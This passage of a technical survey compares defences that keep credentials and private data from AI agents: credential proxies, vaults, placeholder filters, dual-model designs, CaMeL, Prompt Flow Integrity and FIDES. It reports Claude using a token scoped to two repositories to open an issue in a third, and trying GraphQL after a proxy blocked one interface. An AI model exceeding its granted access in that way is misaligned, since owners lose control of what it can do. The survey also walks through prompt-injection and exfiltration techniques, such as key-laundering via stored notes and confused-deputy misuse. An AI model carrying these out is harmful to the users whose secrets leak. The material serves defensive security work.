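Ma and Schmid don't dispute this. They describe the summary as a declared release that an auditor can inspect, unlike a copy that the runtime obtains by accident. They also argue that three limits remain even when the distance is 1. The runtime can't carry out an unauthorized action. It can't use the reference to obtain more of the document, so messages and memory can contain only what the summary released. Each authorized read produces one summary, subject to the limits on fields and text.

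Giving the runtime a summary and a reference to the full text works well for a long contract. If the summary includes the parties named in the first paragraph but not the price on page nine, a hijacked runtime learns the parties but not the price. This method helps little when the whole secret fits in the summary, because the reference then hides nothing more.

The limit per read also depends on how the tools work. If a tool can return a document page by page, the runtime could request each page and collect a new summary every time. Theorem 3 accounts for this by adding up the distances, but the summary rules don't limit the number of reads. A designer would have to limit it separately, as with the number of comparisons.

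### Releasing only what the task needs

A designer who knows what the agent has to decide can make a summary less revealing. Ma and Schmid note that a summary containing only metadata, such as a document's type and size, has a distance of 0 between secrets with the same metadata. Structured fields can also have a low distance if they contain only tokens, while short excerpts of natural language can reach 1. For the reminder job, the field "overdue: yes" would be enough, and the text of the invoice could stay hidden.

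In Xu and colleagues' method for choosing what to release, the application prepares several versions of a message, such as a full explanation, a redacted summary and a single fact. The system then picks the version with the lowest estimated risk among those that still let the recipient do its job. In their scheduling example, a coordinator receives one possible meeting time without learning why the person is busy at other times.

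In 600 test runs, agents using this method completed 56.7% of their tasks, compared with 37.3% for agents that shared everything. The best attacker's gain from internal traffic fell from 32.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Shorter messages may therefore help the recipient as well as protect the secret, at least with the small models tested.

The method does less well when no safe version is sufficient. Xu and colleagues tested this on 400 cases in which the recipient often needed evidence derived from the private data. Agents using the method succeeded in 68.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for agents that shared everything, but the share of cases with a forbidden disclosure fell from 58.4% to 4.2%. They then added a disclosure budget and a trusted broker that could do the private part of the computation and return only an authorized result. Success rose to 80.4%, and forbidden disclosures fell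 to 1.6% of cases. The system sent 41.6% of the cases to the broker.

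## Using a credential without holding it

This trade-off doesn't apply to a password or an API key, because the agent never has to reason about it. The runtime can receive the same placeholder whatever the key's value, or no placeholder at all, so any two keys are at distance 0 by Ma and Schmid's measure.

Something still has to present the real key to the service, and that is the job of the credential proxy.

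### One request from the sandbox and back

Many online services identify a caller by one line of the request, the "Authorization header", which contains a key or token. A program normally writes that line itself and so has to hold the key. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes how a proxy takes over this step in Claude Tag, an agent that people call on from the workplace chat program Slack. Suppose an employee asks it whether the company has paid a certain invoice, and the answer is in an online accounting service:

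1. Some time earlier, an administrator saved the accounting service's key in a credential store and listed the web addresses it is for. Nobody can display the key again after that.
2. The employee's message starts a sandbox for that conversation. The sandbox contains no keys.
3. The agent writes an ordinary web request for the invoice's status, without a key, and sends it.
4. The request reaches Agent Proxy, the network boundary around the sandbox, which compares the destination with the administrator's rules. If the address belongs to a saved connection, the proxy fetches the key and adds it. If the rules allow the address but no connection covers it, the request continues without a key. The proxy blocks everything else.
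5. The accounting service receives a normal authenticated request and replies.
6. The reply goes back to the sandbox, and the agent posts the answer in Slack.

The proxy can add a key to a request only if it can parse the request, which limits the kinds of traffic it can carry. Agent Proxy handles only web requests, so an agent can't use it to log in to a server over SSH or query a database in the database's own protocol, even if the administrator has allowed that host.

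### Placeholders for programs that expect a key

Many command-line programs won't send a request unless they find a key. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) shows a simple way around this for agents on Google's Gemini service. The agent sets its GitHub token to "dummy", which satisfies the program's check, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces "dummy" with the real token in requests to GitHub. Unlike a reference, this placeholder doesn't have to be hard to guess, because its safety depends on where the proxy sends the real token.

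Anthropic offers the same thing for its hosted agents. According to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the real key is added to the request at the network boundary if the developer has approved the destination. When the developer changes a key, running sessions use the new one from their next call.

The protection depends heavily on which hosts can receive the key. According to Anthropic's *Credentials* reference, a developer can list up to 16 entries, each covering a host or a group of hosts, or choose "unrestricted", which makes the proxy fill in the key for any host the sandbox may contact. If the sandbox may contact the whole internet, a hijacked agent could then send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the proxy would supply the real key.

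The developer also chooses whether the proxy looks for placeholders in the request's headers, its body or both. The body is riskier because it can contain text that the service will store. For example, if a note-taking service is on the approved list, a hijacked agent could save a note consisting of the placeholder. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the real key, and the agent could then open the note and read the key. Restricting substitution to headers prevents this, but some services read the key from the body.

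### Anthropic's vault and Git proxy

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, has two further ways to keep tokens out of the sandbox. The first is for tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Many of these services use OAuth, which lets a person give a program access to an account with a token instead of a password. Anthropic stores the OAuth tokens in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, the call goes to a dedicated proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential in the vault, then makes the call itself. The harness, which is the program around the model, never receives the credential either, so the design doesn't depend on trusting the harness.

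According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, each of these credentials is tied to one server address that can't be changed later. A developer can replace the secret but can't read it back. The vault keeps the token away from the agent, but the page warns that anyone with an API key for the same workspace can start a session that uses the vault.

The second arrangement is for Git, the program most software developers use to track changes to their code. Anthropic describes using a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then wiring the token "into the local git remote" so that the agent can download and upload changes without handling the token. This wording does not make entirely clear where the token is stored. Git can store a repository's address, including any token in it, in a plain text file that an agent could open.

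*Managed Agents*, a developer reference for the service, states that the token never enters the container. Uploads and downloads pass through a Git proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the container. Anthropic's newer *Accessing GitHub* explains what the token is for and promises that the service won't repeat it in its responses, but doesn't say where the token is kept.

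An agent uses both arrangements when it proposes a change on GitHub, known as a pull request. It uploads its work through the Git proxy, then opens the pull request through an MCP tool, which uses a different credential, kept in the vault. An administrator who wants to cut off a misbehaving agent has to block both routes.

### GitHub's separate containers

GitHub had a more awkward starting point. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs each job on a virtual machine where all the programs trust one another, and keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that any of them can read. Microsoft's researchers extracted an API key from an agent running in this kind of setting. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains how a newer product, Agentic Workflows, splits the machine into containers:

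- The agent's container has no keys, and its internet traffic passes through a firewall.
- An API proxy holds the key for the language model, which the agent has to call constantly.
- A gateway holds the keys for the agent's other tools and starts the programs that use them.

*api proxy sidecar*, a guide to the API proxy, describes how the proxy removes any authentication header the agent has written, then inserts the real key. Otherwise, an attacker could include their own model key in a prompt injection and have the agent send the company's data to an approved AI provider under the attacker's account. A rule that checks only the destination would allow this request, and the attacker might then be able to retrieve the data.

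A coding agent also needs the compilers and other programs on the machine. GitHub gives it a read-only view of the machine's whole file system and covers selected locations with empty folders. This avoids installing the programs a second time, but it protects only those locations. If a program leaves a key somewhere the designers didn't think of, the agent can read it.

GitHub also assumes that an agent without secrets can still do damage, for instance by flooding a project with pointless bug reports. The agent can read from GitHub directly, but its writes go into a buffer. After the agent finishes, fixed checks reject kinds of changes that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted web addresses. This makes the agent less flexible, since it can't see the results of its changes and respond to them within the same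 run.

### A healthcare sidecar and a programming language

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit had found 12 API keys in one agent's start-up file and another agent's credentials in a file that every process on its machine could read. In the design, each agent has a "sidecar", a second container that runs beside it and holds the keys. The agent sends its request to the sidecar at a local address, and the sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. The sidecar can also limit the number, size and destination of requests.

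The paper's results from 90 days of operation don't show how well the sidecar works. In Maiti's comparison of the successive versions, the sidecar appears only in the target system, which the company was still moving to. The hardened machines already in use kept their keys in files with tighter permissions.

*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) builds the separation into a programming language for agents. A program that needs the payment service Stripe requests access and receives a value of type Identity. The program can use this value to make a request, but the language prevents it from converting the value to text, saving it or passing it to a tool that prints output. The system running the program adds the real token to the request. In Kizito's tests, printing the value showed only the provider's name, and the token didn't appear in the program's memory.

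However, that system reads the token from its own environment variables. Turn can stop a hijacked model from printing a key, but it can't protect the key from an attacker who has taken over the software that runs the program.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's vault in September 2026. They ran code in its sandbox in two experiments, each with access to one connector, a saved link to an outside service. Before each of the 16 probes, they wrote down what should happen if the vault worked.

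| What the code tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Call GitHub's API without supplying a key | GitHub accepted the call as authenticated |
| Look for a key in environment variables, 12 common file locations and the request itself | No key |
| Call three websites that repeat back whatever headers they receive | No key in the replies |
| Call OpenAI's API, which neither connector covered | OpenAI rejected the call for lack of a key |
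| Ask two cloud platforms' internal addresses for credentials | No answer within six seconds |

All 16 probes had the expected result. The first row is needed to interpret the others, because a sandbox with no internet connection would also have leaked nothing. The results show that the vault authenticated a request to the right service while the key stayed out of every place the researchers checked.

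One of the two connectors, for the economic statistics database FRED, didn't work, though. FRED requires the key in the web address, but the vault had been set up to send it in a header, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately from the 16 security probes because the mistake exposed nothing. The failure shows that a proxy must be set up to send each key in the way the service requires, and that moving keys into a vault doesn't check this.

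The researchers left more untested than they tested. They didn't test redirects, in which a service answers a request by pointing to another address, and a poorly designed proxy might send the key there. They also didn't test an approved service that an attacker had taken over, tools that control a web browser, or the vault's exchange of an expired OAuth token for a new one. They searched for keys by their usual formats, which could miss a key in an unfamiliar format. The probes were a fixed script written by the vault's makers, and no hijacked agent searched for a way around the vault. The test is decent evidence that the basic mechanism works, but it provides little evidence about whether the vault would stop a determined attacker.

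Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of 1 to 5. They judged that the vault lowers the score for pasting secrets into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the score for a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

### Misusing a key without reading it

That second threat remains because a hijacked agent doesn't need to read a key to misuse it. It can ask the accounting service to change a vendor's bank details, and if the service's address is on the approved list, the proxy will add the key. Security researchers call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists this as one of four threats that a system must withstand even when an attacker controls everything the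 model writes.

Hiding the key still limits what the attacker can do. An attacker who steals a key can use it from their own computer, at any hour, until somebody replaces it. Anthropic notes that the tokens in its early design would have let a thief start new sessions without restrictions. If the key is hidden, the attacker has to work through the hijacked agent while it is running, and each request has to pass through a proxy that can limit and record it.

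The usual way to limit misuse of a credential is to narrow its permissions. GitHub offers tokens that can only read a repository's contents, which is all an agent that reviews code needs. But developers can easily grant more by accident. The permissions table in Anthropic's GitHub guide lists the same broad permission, "repo", for copying a private repository and for creating pull requests. A reviewing agent with that permission could also change the code.

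Limiting a token to certain repositories may also restrict an agent less than it appears to. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes a token that its owner had limited to two repositories. Claude used it to create an issue (a bug report or discussion) in a third. The limit didn't apply because GitHub lets any authenticated user open issues in any public repository. A proxy in front of GitHub had blocked the attempt through one of GitHub's interfaces. But Claude also tried GraphQL, which uses the same web address for harmless and harmful requests, so a proxy that checks only addresses can't distinguish them. An attacker could have used such an issue to publish private data.

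A stronger check therefore has to examine the action as well as its destination. GitHub's buffer does this for writes to its own site, and PREVIEW-COMMIT does it more generally. Both separate authorization from the credential. Under PREVIEW-COMMIT, for example, the executor would refuse a change of bank details that the policy engine hadn't approved.

The same problem can arise without an attacker. In Claude Tag, everyone in a Slack channel gets the same access through the agent. If the channel's agent can query the payroll database, every member of the channel can in effect query it too. Anthropic presents this shared access as an advantage because administrators can predict what the agent can do. In private messages, the agent uses the person's own accounts instead.

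### Stealing access to the proxy

A proxy also needs a way to check which requests should get a credential, and whatever it relies on becomes valuable to attackers. Anthropic's MCP proxy accepts a session token, so someone who stole the token and could reach the proxy could make authenticated calls without seeing the credentials in the vault. Maiti's sidecar answers requests at a local address, so malicious code in the agent's container could use it directly.

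Making such tokens short-lived limits how long a thief can use them. Binding them to a workload, meaning one particular running program, goes further. The program has to prove its identity with each request, so a copied token is useless on the attacker's computer. Dantuluri and Sundi combine both measures in an "authorization broker", which issues tokens and checks every tool call. When one agent passes part of its job to another, the broker issues a new token whose permissions satisfy

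cap₂ ⊆ cap₁

where cap₁ is the set of actions that the first token allows and cap₂ is the set that the new one allows. The second agent can receive the same permissions or fewer, but never more. If the first agent may read and pay invoices and the second only has to read one of them, the new token can cover just that. Before each call, the broker verifies the token's signature, checks that nobody has revoked it, confirms which program is presenting it and compares the call with its restrictions.

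The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a random test. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked second agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one powerful credential. The contrast is less impressive than it looks because 1.5 is simply the average size of the jobs in the simulation and 8,100 is the size of the simulated company. The test does show that the damage depends on the job and doesn't grow with the company. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product, and they tested the broker without a live language model.

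They also confirmed that a stolen token works if the attacker can present the identity of the rightful program. An attacker who has hijacked the runtime may not need to steal a token, because the runtime is the rightful program and can use its own for as long as the session lasts. Short lifetimes don't help much if the system keeps renewing the token. Binding and expiry protect against theft, but only narrow permissions and checks on each action restrict a hijacked agent that is still running.

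Administrators need to be able to stop the session as well as withdraw the credential. In Managed Agents, changes to a vault reach running sessions through periodic checks. But when a developer retires a whole vault, the service erases its secrets and lets running sessions continue, so a hijacked session could keep using any other access it has.

### Secrets that come back in a reply

Even if an agent's requests contain no real credential, the service's response can expose one. An error message might repeat the request's headers, for example, and an OAuth login ends with the service returning a new token. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that handles the login case by keeping the real token outside the agent's sandbox and giving the sandbox a placeholder. For programs that can't work this way, a setting called "passthrough" delivers the real token to the sandbox. Anthropic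 removes sensitive values from the error messages it reports when a developer tests whether a stored credential still works.

This kind of filtering is more reliable than the output filters that missed many leaks in AgentLeak, because a key can't be paraphrased and the proxy knows exactly which string it added. The filter can still miss a key that the service returns in a different encoding, so it should also check for common encodings of the key.

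The proxy also can't recognize a secret it has never seen. If the agent's credential allows it to create new API keys, a hijacked agent can request one, and the service will return it in an ordinary reply. The proxy could check replies for common key formats, but it is safer to use a credential that can't create keys.

### Data fetched with a hidden key

The largest gap is that the proxy doesn't protect the data the key gives access to. When the agent requests last month's invoices from the accounting service, the proxy hides the key but delivers the invoices in full. Vendors, amounts and bank details all enter the context window, where a hijacked runtime can copy them as easily as if it held the key.

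Destination rules limit where the runtime can send this data directly, but approved services often let their users publish content. An agent that can read a private code repository and comment on a public one can copy text from the first to the second without contacting an unapproved address. When GitHub described Agentic Workflows, it was planning controls based on whether a repository is public or private, which would help with this case.

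To keep the invoices from the runtime, a gateway has to replace them with references before the reply arrives. A proxy is well placed to do this because the reply already passes through it. But this takes more knowledge of the service than adding a key, which requires only the service's address and where the key goes in the request. To replace the sensitive parts of a reply, the proxy has to know what the reply contains, and every service arranges its data differently.

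## Hiding values from the model but not from the program around it

The harness is better placed than a proxy to make such replacements, because every tool result already passes through it on the way to the model. Several systems therefore hide values inside the agent's own program. The model works with placeholders or variable names, while the program keeps the real values and fills them in when needed. This is weaker than plaintext confinement, because an attacker who takes over the program gets all the real values. But developers can add it to an existing agent with less work, and some versions let the model read much more.

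### Hiding local data from the model's provider

While auditing agent logs, Xia and Park (2026, *SlotGuard*) found that a routine command for listing running programs had printed an API key, because one program's command line contained it. Nobody had typed the key into the chat, but it still entered the transcript that the harness sends to the model's provider.

SlotGuard is a filter that runs on the user's side, between the agent and the provider. Xia and Park assume that the provider runs the model correctly but may keep what it receives. They trust the local runtime, its tools and its files. The filter works in four steps:

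1. It searches prompts and tool results for sensitive values, using rules for things like file paths, email addresses and key formats. An optional small model on the user's computer can suggest others, such as a revealing file name. The filter accepts a suggestion only if that exact text is in the input.
2. It replaces each value and records the pair in a table for that session.
3. It sends the altered transcript to the provider.
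4. When the model requests a tool call, the filter restores the real values locally. For a path, it first checks that the placeholder is in the table, has the right type and stays within the folders the agent may use.

SlotGuard hides sensitive values but keeps the structure of the original. For example, it turns the path "/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf" into "[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf". This removes the names and the mention of a layoff but still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. Plain redaction would replace every path with a word like PATH and every key with API_KEY. The model then couldn't distinguish a Python file from a PDF, and it might treat the key as unset.

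The filter replaces a key with a random fake in the same format. The fake depends only on the format, so it reveals nothing else about the key. The format can still be informative, for instance if one company's keys all begin with the same letters.

### How well SlotGuard worked

Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. None leaked with SlotGuard, but 23.5% leaked with each of two simpler methods: placeholders that name the type of secret, and a version that used only SlotGuard's realistic fakes. Both simpler methods missed all 200 credentials that appeared in separate pieces. SlotGuard caught them because it also records how protected values relate to fragments and variants of them elsewhere in the session.

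The fakes and path-shaped placeholders mattered for getting work done, as a test on 200 tasks showed:

| Model | Unprotected | Plain redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Four quite different models all scored 2.5% with plain redaction, which suggests that redaction made nearly all the tasks impossible rather than harder. An agent whose work depends less on exact file names would probably lose less. In a smaller test of 12 tasks, SlotGuard completed ten. It completed six without the fake credentials, and six when its placeholders no longer kept the ends of paths.

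These results come from synthetic workloads in which Xia and Park planted the secrets themselves, so the zero applies only to the kinds of secret they thought of. They didn't test an attacker who tries to infer hidden values from the surrounding text. In a set of 24 awkward inputs, the filter failed to reject one, a path to the administrator's private login key.

### Repeated values and hijacked models

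SlotGuard identifies a path, name or similar value by

identifier = HMAC(k, type ‖ value),

where k is a secret key that changes with each session. This is the kind of keyed hash that Ma and Schmid avoid, because equal values get equal identifiers. SlotGuard needs that property so the model can recognize a file it last saw twenty calls ago. The price is that the provider can tell when two documents mention the same client, even though it can't read the name. A provider that only stores transcripts can't plant a guessed value and look for a match, but one that cooperated with the sender of an invoice could.

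Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard can't stop data theft through prompt injection or protect a compromised runtime. The model sees only a placeholder for the key, but the local runtime inserts the real key into tool calls that need it. A hijacked model could write a command that sends the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the runtime might replace it with the real key. A credential proxy prevents this by checking the destination, but Xia and Park describe checks only on the placeholder. An attacker inside the runtime wouldn't need to hijack the model, since the original values and the table are both there.

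### Two models and a controller

Other systems use variables for nearly the opposite purpose. They hide text from the model because it may contain instructions, whether or not it is secret. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two language models. The privileged model has the tools but reads only trusted input, mainly from the user. The quarantined model reads everything else and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, it works like this:

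1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

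Only the quarantined model reads the email, and it cannot delete anything, even if the email contains an order to delete the whole mailbox. Text from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged one, because that text could contain the same order. Willison allows an exception for answers that software can verify, such as a category chosen from a fixed list.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to trick the user, for instance with a request to paste a block of scrambled text, which is really the user's own data, into the attacker's website.

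Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another flaw. An attacker can change a value in the user's plan without changing the plan itself. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and it may return the attacker's address if the attacker has added instructions to the notes. The privileged model will then send the document there.

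### CaMeL's interpreter

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the DeepMind researchers dealt with this in their system, CaMeL. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind Bob about a meeting, the program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address.

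A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which variables came from which others. Here it records that the address came from an email, so an outsider may have chosen it. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks whether the user's policies already treat that address as trusted. If they don't, it can ask the user. CaMeL calls these records "capabilities", but unlike capabilities in Capsicum and CHERI, they are tags on data that record where a value came from and who may read it.

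The split can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own device might do it. The provider of the planning model would then receive the request but none of the emails. Unlike SlotGuard, this setup would not need to detect the sensitive parts first, but the interpreter would still hold every email in readable form.

CaMeL's main burden is on its users, who have to write and maintain the policies and respond to the interpreter's approval prompts. People who get many such prompts tend to start approving them without reading them.

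### Prompt Flow Integrity's alerts

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) relies more directly on the user's approval. Its design has a trusted agent with access to all the user's tools and an untrusted agent with limited access. The program replaces untrusted tool results with names such as #DATA0 before the trusted agent sees them. To get a conference's date and location from a webpage, the trusted agent asks the untrusted agent for them and receives the names #DATA2 and #DATA3.

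The program alerts the user when the trusted agent puts hidden data into its final answer or into an action that the untrusted agent couldn't take itself, such as sending an email. It also alerts the user when the trusted agent tries to follow instructions in the data. For example, an agent that has to install software may need to read and follow the installation guide. The alert shows the user the text and its source, and if the user approves, the text enters the trusted agent's context unchanged.

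In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on 81.4% of tasks with an ordinary agent and on none with Prompt Flow Integrity. However, Kim and colleagues counted every alert as a successful defence because the user might refuse. The attack success rate would be higher for users who approve alerts out of habit. Users saw about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 if the program had asked about every tool call.

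The agents also had trouble with the placeholders. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that an ordinary agent had completed and theirs had not. In 54.6% of them, the trusted agent had used the data names incorrectly. Any design built on references faces this practical problem, although the models date from 2024 and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

Prompt Flow Integrity does little to keep data secret. Its alerts depend on whether the data might be hostile, so confidential data from a trusted source doesn't trigger them. For example, if the user has marked a private calendar as trusted, its entries go straight into the trusted agent's context, and the agent can email them without an alert.

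### Labels on everything the agent reads

To protect secrets as well, a program has to record how confidential each piece of data is. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that does this. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label. The simplest confidentiality labels are "public" and "secret", but a label can also list permitted readers, as in Kravchenko and colleagues' system. The agent's context has a label too, which becomes stricter as the model reads more.

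Microsoft's documentation illustrates the rule with an agent that handles bug reports on a public GitHub project. An attacker has hidden instructions in a report, telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment:

| What the agent reads | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Its instructions | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The bug report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
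| The file of secrets | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |

The context's label always takes the stricter value for each of its parts. When the agent tries to post the comment, the program refuses because the context's label exceeds the limit on the comment tool, which accepts only public data. It would also refuse a harmless comment, because it can't determine which parts of the context influenced what the model wrote. FIDES therefore adds a way to keep the context's label from rising.

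### Variables and limited answers in FIDES

When a tool returns something whose label is stricter than the context's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the planner might see the date of an email but only variable names for the subject and body. Data that wouldn't change the context's label stays readable, so the planner sees more than it would in a design that hides every result.

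Sometimes the planner has to know what a variable contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar:

1. The planner requests the emails and receives variables.
2. It has an isolated model without tools read them and say whether any of them asks for a meeting. The program restricts the answer to "yes" or "no".
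3. The planner looks at the answer.
4. If it is "yes", the planner has the isolated model extract the details into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A hostile email can make the isolated model give the wrong answer or invent a meeting. But it can't get new instructions to the planner, because the planner reads only one word. The program enforces this with constrained decoding, which restricts the isolated model's output to a given format. Unlike the fixed operations in *AOHP*'s vault, a language model can answer questions that no programmer foresaw, but the text it reads can also mislead it.

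FIDES records an answer's format in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whereas free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore let the planner act on a "yes" from an untrusted email but not on a sentence from it.

This limit applies to each answer, not to the total. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label is the same after ten answers as after one, even though ten answers can identify one amount among 1,024. The planner chooses the questions, so an attacker who hasn't hijacked it can't easily direct such a search. A policy that had to hold even against a hijacked planner would need to count the answers separately.

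### What the guarantee and the tests cover

Costa and colleagues show that their labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if the agent makes a fixed series of tool calls, changing only the secret data doesn't change the public results an observer sees. The guarantee doesn't cover timing. It also doesn't cover what the observer can learn from which calls the agent makes, since the agent may choose them after reading the secret. Covering the choice of calls would essentially mean blocking every publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that might read secret data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

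The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With the policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still open a variable and read the attacker's text. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent after they excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or the policies allowed.

The variables generally let agents complete more tasks under the checks. With the checks on, the ordinary agent's success on banking tasks without an attack fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, while FIDES completed 52.5%. Across the benchmark's four settings, FIDES did better by about 8 percentage points on average, and by 16 with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. It did worse on travel tasks, completing 41% against the ordinary agent's 73%, because the policies seldom blocked the ordinary agent there and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables.

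These experiments provide little evidence about hiding secrets from a model. The program created variables only for untrusted data, so the model could still read confidential data from a trusted source. The policies only controlled where that data could go. The tests also left out the restriction to formats such as "yes" or "no", because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

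Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on May 20 that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents, from version 1.3.0. Microsoft marked it experimental and released it only for the Python edition. Developers can have the program block a forbidden call, ask a person to approve it, or only track the labels.

By default, the framework also hides untrusted tool results from the main model. In the bug-report example, the model would see a variable name in place of the attacker's text, so it would probably never look for the secrets. But this setting hides only untrusted data, and the secrets file is labeled "trusted, private". If the agent opened the file for some other reason, the file's contents would enter the context and go to the model's provider.

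The defaults for unlabelled data favour protection against injection too. The framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public according to the announcement, but as untrusted and public according to the documentation. The second default is safer against hostile text, but neither protects a secret. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the program treats the salaries as public and could let the agent post them.

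FIDES was still changing in November 2026. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November 7 version that stops the program from filling in hidden values before the policy has approved the call. The notes for a November 13 version describe a new FIDES setting as experimental and list a fix to how labels carry over when an agent reloads an earlier conversation. In this design, a bug in the agent's program can remove the protection. For example, if the program lost a label while reloading a conversation, it could treat a private document as public.

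### Compared with full confinement

The designs make different assumptions about who can be trusted, and so a compromised program would expose different things:

| Design | Not trusted | Trusted | What a compromised agent program would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotGuard | The model's provider | The local runtime, tools and files | The original values and the table of placeholders |
| Two-model pattern | Outside text and the model that reads it | The controller and the privileged model | Every variable and the use of every tool |
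| CaMeL | Outside text and the model that reads it | The interpreter and the planning model | Every variable, without the limits that the tags impose |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | Outside text and the agent that reads it | The surrounding program and the trusted agent | The stored data and the access tokens of both agents |
| FIDES | Outside text | The program that tracks labels, and the model's provider | Every variable and the whole context |
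| SecureClaw | The entire runtime | The gateway, data store, policy engine and executor | References and planning summaries |

Labels work best when an agent has to read a lot. If an employee asks whether a vendor's new contract is worse than last year's, SecureClaw's summaries might cut off the terms that changed. With labels, the agent can read both contracts in full and answer the employee, while the program blocks it from sending outsiders anything based on them.

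But the contracts are then in the context window, so their text goes to the model's provider. Costa and colleagues assume that no attacker can observe those exchanges, an assumption that Xia and Park reject. The labels also protect nothing if an attacker takes over the program that tracks them, for instance through a bug like those that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenClaw.

A designer can combine the two approaches. A gateway outside the runtime could replace the vendor's bank account number with a reference, and the agent could read the rest of the contract under a label that keeps it inside the company. If an attacker took over the agent's program, the attacker would get the terms of the contract but not the account number.

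## Deciding what to hide and covering every read

A gateway can hide the account number in that contract by replacing it, but only if the gateway recognizes the number as sensitive and the agent has no other way to open the contract. Ma and Schmid assume both conditions in their proofs. They call false assurance the main risk of deploying their design, because a company may rely on the guarantee when its own systems don't meet the conditions.

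### What detectors miss

Many companies already use software that searches text for personal data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compared four such tools with annotators who had read a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. All four tools missed seven of the eleven types of sensitive data the annotators had marked. All four look for US Social Security numbers, but their recall (the share of real cases they find) varied widely. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio recognized 97% of the documents containing one, while the language service in Microsoft's Azure cloud recognized 70%.

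Presidio does well there because the numbers have a fixed format. But on the *REDACT* benchmark (2026), it found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also found only 2% of details that the text gave only in part.

These percentages depend on what the testers count as sensitive. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) notes that public datasets differ on whether to count a business phone number or the last four digits of a credit card. When Hsu and Berlin relabelled one dataset under a single definition, 59% to 86% of the positive examples in five categories had a label only in the original version. Many were bare numbers in sentences that didn't indicate what the number was. A vendor's recall figure may therefore be a poor guide to how well its tool detects the fields a particular company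 wants to hide.

Sensitivity can also depend on the surrounding data. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, point out that an address may belong to a public office or to somebody's home, and that a hospital's coordinates may be harmless in one region and dangerous to publish in a war zone. They tested detectors on 2,061 table columns. Presidio and a Google tool found 62% and 63% of the sensitive ones. The language model Qwen3 14B found 97%, but only 57% of the columns it flagged were sensitive. When it reconsidered each flagged column in the context of the whole table, 73% of the columns it still flagged were sensitive, and it found 94% of all the sensitive columns.

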